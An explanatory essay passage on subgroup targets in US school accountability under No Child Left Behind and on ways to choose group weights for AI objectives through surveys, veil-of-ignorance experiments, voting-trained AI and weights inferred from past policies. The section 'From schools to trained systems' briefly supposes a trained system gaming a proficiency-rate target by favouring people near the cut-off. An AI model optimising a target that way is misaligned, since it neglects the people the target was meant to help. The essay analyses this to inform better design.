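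Each state chose its own minimum group size, often 30 or 40 pupils. With a minimum of 40, a school with 39 disabled pupils had no separate target for them. In 2006, the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving out the scores of nearly two million pupils when they reported results by race. But lower minimums would have made the results less reliable. Even with 40 pupils and a proficiency rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

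Diverse schools also had more chances to fail, because every subgroup had to pass. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger warned about this in *Unintended Consequences of Racial Subgroup Rules* (2003), a study of earlier state schemes. They found no association between subgroup targets and minority pupils' scores.

### Pupils near the cut-off

The proficiency cut-off created a different problem. Suppose proficiency requires 60 points, and tutoring would raise any pupil's score by 5. Tutoring a pupil with 57 points adds one proficient pupil, while tutoring one with 35 or 80 adds none. A school under pressure to raise its proficiency rate therefore has a reason to neglect its weakest pupils, even in the subgroups the law was meant to protect.

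In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, just after the Act became law, with fifth-graders from the year before who had similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in both reading and maths, but the weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, did not. A similar local scheme in 1996 had the same effect. The cut-offs varied between grades and years, and the gains tended to move with them. This makes it more likely that teachers were responding to the target than that weak pupils were harder to help.

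Schools and states could also change which pupils were counted or what counted as proficient. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that, after Florida introduced an earlier testing scheme, schools classified more low-scoring pupils as disabled, which removed them from the results. A 2009 federal study reported that nearly a third of states had recently lowered their proficiency standards.

Even so, the Act seems to have helped many pupils. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, 2011) compared states that already had school accountability with states where the Act introduced it. It used scores from a national test that carried no penalties, so schools had little reason to teach to it. By 2007, the Act had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 59th percentile. The weakest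 pupils gained too, but fourth-grade reading didn't improve.

This differs from the Chicago results for the weakest pupils, perhaps because Dee and Jacob looked at many states over several years, while Neal and Schanzenbach looked at one city just after the law passed. Dee and Jacob also estimated the effect of the whole Act, not the separate contribution of its subgroup targets. Douglas Lauen and Michael Gaddis's *Shining a Light or Fumbling in the Dark?* (2012) studied those targets directly in North Carolina and found that pressure over a particular subgroup raised its scores, more in maths than in reading. Together with Kane and Staiger's earlier result, this is moderate evidence that subgroup targets can help.

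The final target was unattainable. By 2011, about half of all schools were failing to make adequate yearly progress, and the government began to exempt states from the rules. In 2015, Congress replaced the Act with a law that still requires results for each subgroup but lets states set their own goals.

### From schools to trained systems

Training a system on a proficiency rate would likewise reward it for concentrating on pupils near the cut-off, and it could probably identify them more accurately than a teacher. Similarly, the call planner in Mumbai increased listening among high-risk mothers as a group while passing over most of them. Employment rates also have a cut-off, but getting a job changes a person's life far more than scoring two extra points on a test. The concern with employment rates is that people who need a year of help before they can work will get none.

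Other lessons apply less well to AI. Software can't reclassify pupils or lower a standard unless its designers let it, though the organisation that runs it can do both. Some of the schools' gains may also have come from extra effort under the threat of penalties, but a penalty in a reward function can only change how a system uses the resources it has, not add teachers or hours of tutoring. Developers can also correct a bad target by retraining, whereas Congress took almost 14 years to replace the Act.

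Like the schools' targets, Meta's have a minimum size (300 views) and cut-offs (5% and 10% variance). Reducing an ad's variance from 11% to 9% counts towards the target, but reducing it from 40% to 20% doesn't. Guidehouse found more ads just below the cut-offs than just above them. Most ads had low variance anyway, so this isn't evidence of gaming, though the same pattern in a school would be a warning sign.

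Designers can avoid cut-offs by rewarding progress at every level. Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed comparing each pupil's score with the scores of pupils elsewhere who started at the same level, and paying teachers according to how often their pupils score higher. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues tested this scheme in a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, published in 2019 as *Pay by Design*. The scheme raised scores more than paying teachers for their class's average score or average gain, and pupils at all levels of ability benefited.

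## Surveys, votes and past decisions as sources of group weights

Congress chose the proficiency targets for American schools, and a legal settlement set Meta's own targets. A developer who trains a system under a subgroup constraint also needs a weight, a floor or a baseline, which outcome data won't provide. In the two-town example, the agency can calculate that each extra job for group B means two fewer jobs for group A, but not whether that trade is justified. Researchers have tried to get these numbers by asking people, by letting them vote, and by working out what past decisions imply.

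### Asking how much health to give up

Health economists have surveyed the public about such trade-offs in several countries. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, surveyed 965 Americans aged 18 to 69. They told respondents that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Respondents then answered seven questions, each a choice between two government programmes. Programme A always added seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three years for the richest, but its benefit to the poorest fell from eight years in the first question to two in the last.

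The point at which someone switches from B to A indicates how much weight they give the poorest. Suppose a respondent prefers B when it adds four years for the poorest, but A when B adds only three. The researchers assume that this person would be indifferent at 3.5 years. B would then give the poorest half a year more than A and the richest four years less, so a year for the poorest counts about eight times as much as a year for the richest. Shimamoto and colleagues refine this with the alpha-fairness formula, in which the weight on the poorest relative to the richest is

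$$\left(\frac{72}{58}\right)^{\alpha}$$

An $\alpha$ of 9.1 fits this respondent's answers and gives a weight of 7.2. A second formula, based on the absolute gap in years, gives a weight of 6.4.

This was also the median answer, but few people were close to it:

| Answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always chose A, even when B offered more health in total | 30% |
| Chose whichever offered more health in total, or nearly so | 7% |
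| Gave up some total health to help the poorest | 22% |
| Sometimes chose B when it did not help the poorest | 6% |
| Always chose B, even when both groups got less | 35% |

A system trained on the average would answer like the 7%. The 35% who always chose B accepted levelling down in the last question, where B gave the poorest one year less than A and the richest four years less. Some people hold that view, but a respondent who clicked B seven times without reading would have given the same answers. Excluding everyone who gave the same answer throughout would not change the median, but it would remove two thirds of the sample.

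These percentages cover only 440 people. The main analysis excludes the other 525, whose answers fit none of the patterns the researchers had defined as consistent, for instance because they switched back and forth. Median views were similar in Britain and Japan, but Americans were more polarised.

A designer may not need a precise weight. In the two towns, giving B the better places is worthwhile at any weight above two. About 60% of the 440 respondents either gave the poorest a weight above two or always put equality first, so a majority would favour B if people felt the same about jobs as about health. A sizeable minority would still object, which the median doesn't show.

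### Using a weight on a different index

The number that a survey produces also depends on the index. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, compared three measures of lifetime health for the most and least deprived fifths of neighbourhoods in England. They applied the alpha-fairness formula with an $\alpha$ of 10, close to an earlier estimate for the English public:

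| Measure | Most deprived | Least deprived | Weight on the most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 66.4 | 77.6 | 4.8 |
| Years free of disability | 53.4 | 69.4 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.4 | 70.0 | 21.7 |

The last two measures give no value to a year lived with a disability or in less than good health. This widens the gap between the groups, and raising the ratio to the tenth power magnifies the difference. A health service could therefore more than quadruple the priority it gives poor neighbourhoods by changing its measure of health, even if nobody's values had changed.

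The problem is worse for an index with larger gaps. In the top row of the two-town table, 90% of group A and 10% of group B have work. The American survey's $\alpha$ of 9.1 would make a job for B worth about 500 million jobs for A, a view that nobody in the survey expressed. A developer who needs a weight for employment should ask people about employment, using gaps about as large as those the system will face.

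According to Skarda and colleagues, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on the coverage of new treatments in England and Wales, announced in 2025 that it would start measuring how new treatments affect health inequality but would not apply weights to the results. Its committees can still take inequality into account without a weight, but a system that learns from a reward needs a numerical one.

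### Choosing without knowing one's own position

People who answer surveys usually know whether they are rich or poor, and may favour their own side. The veil of ignorance is meant to prevent this. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five online studies. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, though the other three members were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richest fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Randomly selected participants chose before learning which field they would get, and the rest chose afterwards.

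An odds ratio above 1 means that people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose to help the worst-off:

| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Played as a live video game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
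| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no significant effect | |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of those who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, 72% of those who did not know it would do so. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, which suggest a moderate effect.

The choices were also fairly stable. After the harvest, participants chose again for an imagined round in a new field. In the larger repeat, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, would now have earned more under the other principle. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees, only about 30% in either condition kept that choice when it no longer benefited them.

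Liang and Lu treat the choice behind the veil as a matter of attitudes to risk. In the first study, however, participants' attitudes to risk explained only about 7% of the variation in their choices, and whether they mentioned fairness in their reasons explained 51%. They gave those reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds. The effect also persisted when people knew they were playing with bots, which is odd if fairness was the motive, because bots cannot be treated unfairly. Some participants may just have chosen the principle that sounded kinder.

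The last study supports the same conclusion. It showed participants the same bar charts of who would get what but left out phrases such as "most disadvantaged", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect, which means it doesn't prove that the wording was responsible. Even so, a developer who asks the public to choose a principle should test several descriptions, including one that gives only the results.

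These studies also don't produce a weight, because participants chose between two options, and preferring to help the worst-off is compatible with a weight of three, a floor or the max-min rule. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles, because people in some earlier experiments preferred to guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total.

### Training an AI to win votes

Voting avoids the need to ask people about weights. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to divide money in whatever way players would vote for. In each round of their game, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, which was 10 coins or fewer (2 each, for example). Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it.

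Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each poor player puts in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard schemes would divide it as follows:

| Scheme | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

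Each scheme has a drawback. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, the second scheme preserves the initial inequality, and the third gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. They then used reinforcement learning to find a scheme that won as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again:

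| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees had played before, practised for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. The AI's scheme was closest to the third standard scheme, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It had no reliable advantage over that standard scheme when starting wealth was most unequal, winning 47.4% of the vote.

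The training objective contained group weights, although nobody chose them directly. In earlier games, players' votes had depended most on how large their payout was relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players voted on that basis. When the vote was close, an extra coin of payout did five times as much to win over a player who started with 2 coins as one who started with 10.

### Why a majority vote need not protect a minority

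The minority in this game was a rich player with bargaining power. The majority needed that player's money, so it had a reason to treat the player reasonably well. Koster and colleagues also trained a scheme on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings. When starting wealth was unequal, this scheme paid mostly the three poor players and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, and 57.2% of participants preferred the original AI scheme.

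Most groups that a subgroup constraint is meant to protect have no such power. In the job-placement example, if everyone votes for their own best chance of work, policy A beats policy B by 900 votes to 100. Younger clients gain two percentage points under A and older clients lose twelve, but votes don't reflect the size of a gain or loss. Voting can therefore do worse than training on the average. A third policy that gave younger clients one point more than B, but cut older clients' chance to 20%, would also beat B by 900 votes to 100, even though it would put fewer people in work overall.

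*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, mentions combining the voting objective with constraints that protect specific groups, but does not endorse the idea. Such constraints would limit what majorities can do, much as constitutions do. They would help, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to protect and what minimum outcome to guarantee them.

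Players also learned about each scheme by experiencing it rather than reading about it, and they didn't know that one referee was an AI. Koster and colleagues note that people might vote differently if someone explained the schemes to them or they knew who had designed them. Experience is a better basis than a description for voting on a real policy, but people can't try out policies such as pension systems before choosing between them.

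### Inferring weights from past decisions

Public programmes already decide who comes first. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to infer the weights that would justify such decisions, and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score and introduced the payments in randomly chosen villages first, so the researchers could estimate who benefited. Their method has three steps:

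1. Predict how much the payment would change each household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days.
2. Write the value of paying household $i$ as
$$w_i\left(1 + \sum_j \beta_j \Delta_{ij}\right)$$
where $w_i$ is the household's weight, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the predicted treatment effect on outcome $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the importance of that outcome. The 1 stands for the value of paying the household whatever happens next.
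3. Search for the weights that come closest to reproducing the programme's actual ranking.

For example, Björkegren and colleagues estimate a $\beta$ of about 6 for the logarithm of consumption. If the payment raises log consumption by 0.3 for one household and 0.1 for another, the bracketed terms are 2.8 and 1.6. If the programme still ranks the two households equally, it implicitly gives the first 57% of the second's weight.

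To separate the weights from the treatment effects, the method needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the programme's designers give it. Björkegren and colleagues use characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If the designers did care about these characteristics, the estimates would be wrong.

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, which looks like favouritism. But these households also gained much more from the payments, and after allowing for this, their implied weight was slightly below that of others. The next table compares the original ranking with a revised one from 2003 and with the answers of about 420 Mexican residents whom the researchers surveyed in 2023. Each figure is a household's weight relative to one that is otherwise the same:

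| Household | 1999 ranking | 2003 ranking | Residents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Half the income | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

All of these weights are much smaller than the American survey's factor of six or seven, but they compare households within poor villages rather than the richest and poorest fifths of a country.

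Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on residents' preferences. It would have given indigenous households much higher priority, but it would have raised average consumption by only about 1.4% and barely changed sickness or school attendance.

### Mistakes and politics in the inferred weights

The weight of 0.84 for an indigenous household relative to another household is inferred from PROGRESA's ranking, and nobody at the programme chose it. The designers classified households as poor or not by income, then built a score that predicted this classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. They could not have known the treatment effects, because the trial had not yet taken place. The weight therefore describes the priorities implied by the ranking, which may be quite different from what anyone intended.

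The same problem would arise with the US health systems that selected patients by predicted cost. If Black patients stood to benefit as much as equally sick white patients, a developer using this method would infer that the health systems valued Black patients less, when the real cause was that predicted cost was a bad proxy. Training a new system with the inferred weights would build that mistake into its objective.

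If a government steered grants towards marginal constituencies to win votes, the people who live there would appear to have a high weight. If an official discriminated by race and the analyst left race out, the bias could look like a preference for people at a certain income level. Björkegren and colleagues warn about this kind of omission and recommend including both the characteristics that ought to matter and those that might reveal bias.

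The inferred weights also depend on how consumption is measured. When it is measured in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight for indigenous households rises above that of other households. Logarithms count the same number of pesos as a bigger gain for a household that consumes less, so a smaller weight is enough to account for that household's priority. The preference for larger and less educated households was more robust. Inferred weights are therefore more useful for questioning an existing policy than for training a model to replace it.

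### Who should decide

In all these studies, researchers chose the participants, the options and the way to combine the answers. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) argues that training an AI on votes or numerical rewards offers only a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. It suggests choosing participants more carefully, for example by lot, and helping them discuss the options before they vote.

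Some people think the affected groups should decide, not just answer questions. Survey respondents can choose between programmes A and B, but they can't propose a third or dispute the outcome index. Refugees might object that a job within 90 days matters less to them than a job that uses their qualifications, and changing the weight on the 90-day figure wouldn't resolve that objection. The people surveyed are also often not the people affected. Weidinger and colleagues recruited British residents from an online panel, and Shimamoto and colleagues excluded anyone over 69, although older people use the most health care.

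Outsiders may also be more willing to overrule people than those people would like. PROGRESA's ranking implied a higher value on consumption than the households placed on it. The Mexican residents in the survey thought society should value children's health more than they expected parents to value it. The residents may be right, since children can't speak for themselves, but parents who live on these payments know what other expenses the money has to cover.

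The main objection is that groups have an interest in the answer. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, participants who knew their own position were less willing to help the worst-off. Letting each group set its own weight would achieve nothing, because only the ratios between weights matter. If every group doubled its weight, the policy would stay the same. Each group could instead veto any system that might leave it below its baseline, which would be a no-harm constraint that the group itself enforces. But a small group could then block large benefits to others, and its representatives might not speak for all its members. Refugees who have not yet arrived could not take part.

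It would be reasonable to let affected groups help choose the outcomes and the baseline, since they know most about both, and to leave the trade-offs between groups to an elected body that has to defend them in public. Koster and colleagues likewise want elected people, not an AI, to make the final decision. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that community organisations could use Björkegren and colleagues' method to check a proposed policy and take the results to a public hearing without the policymakers' permission. They would still need estimates of who benefits, which in practice requires someone to have run a trial and released the data.
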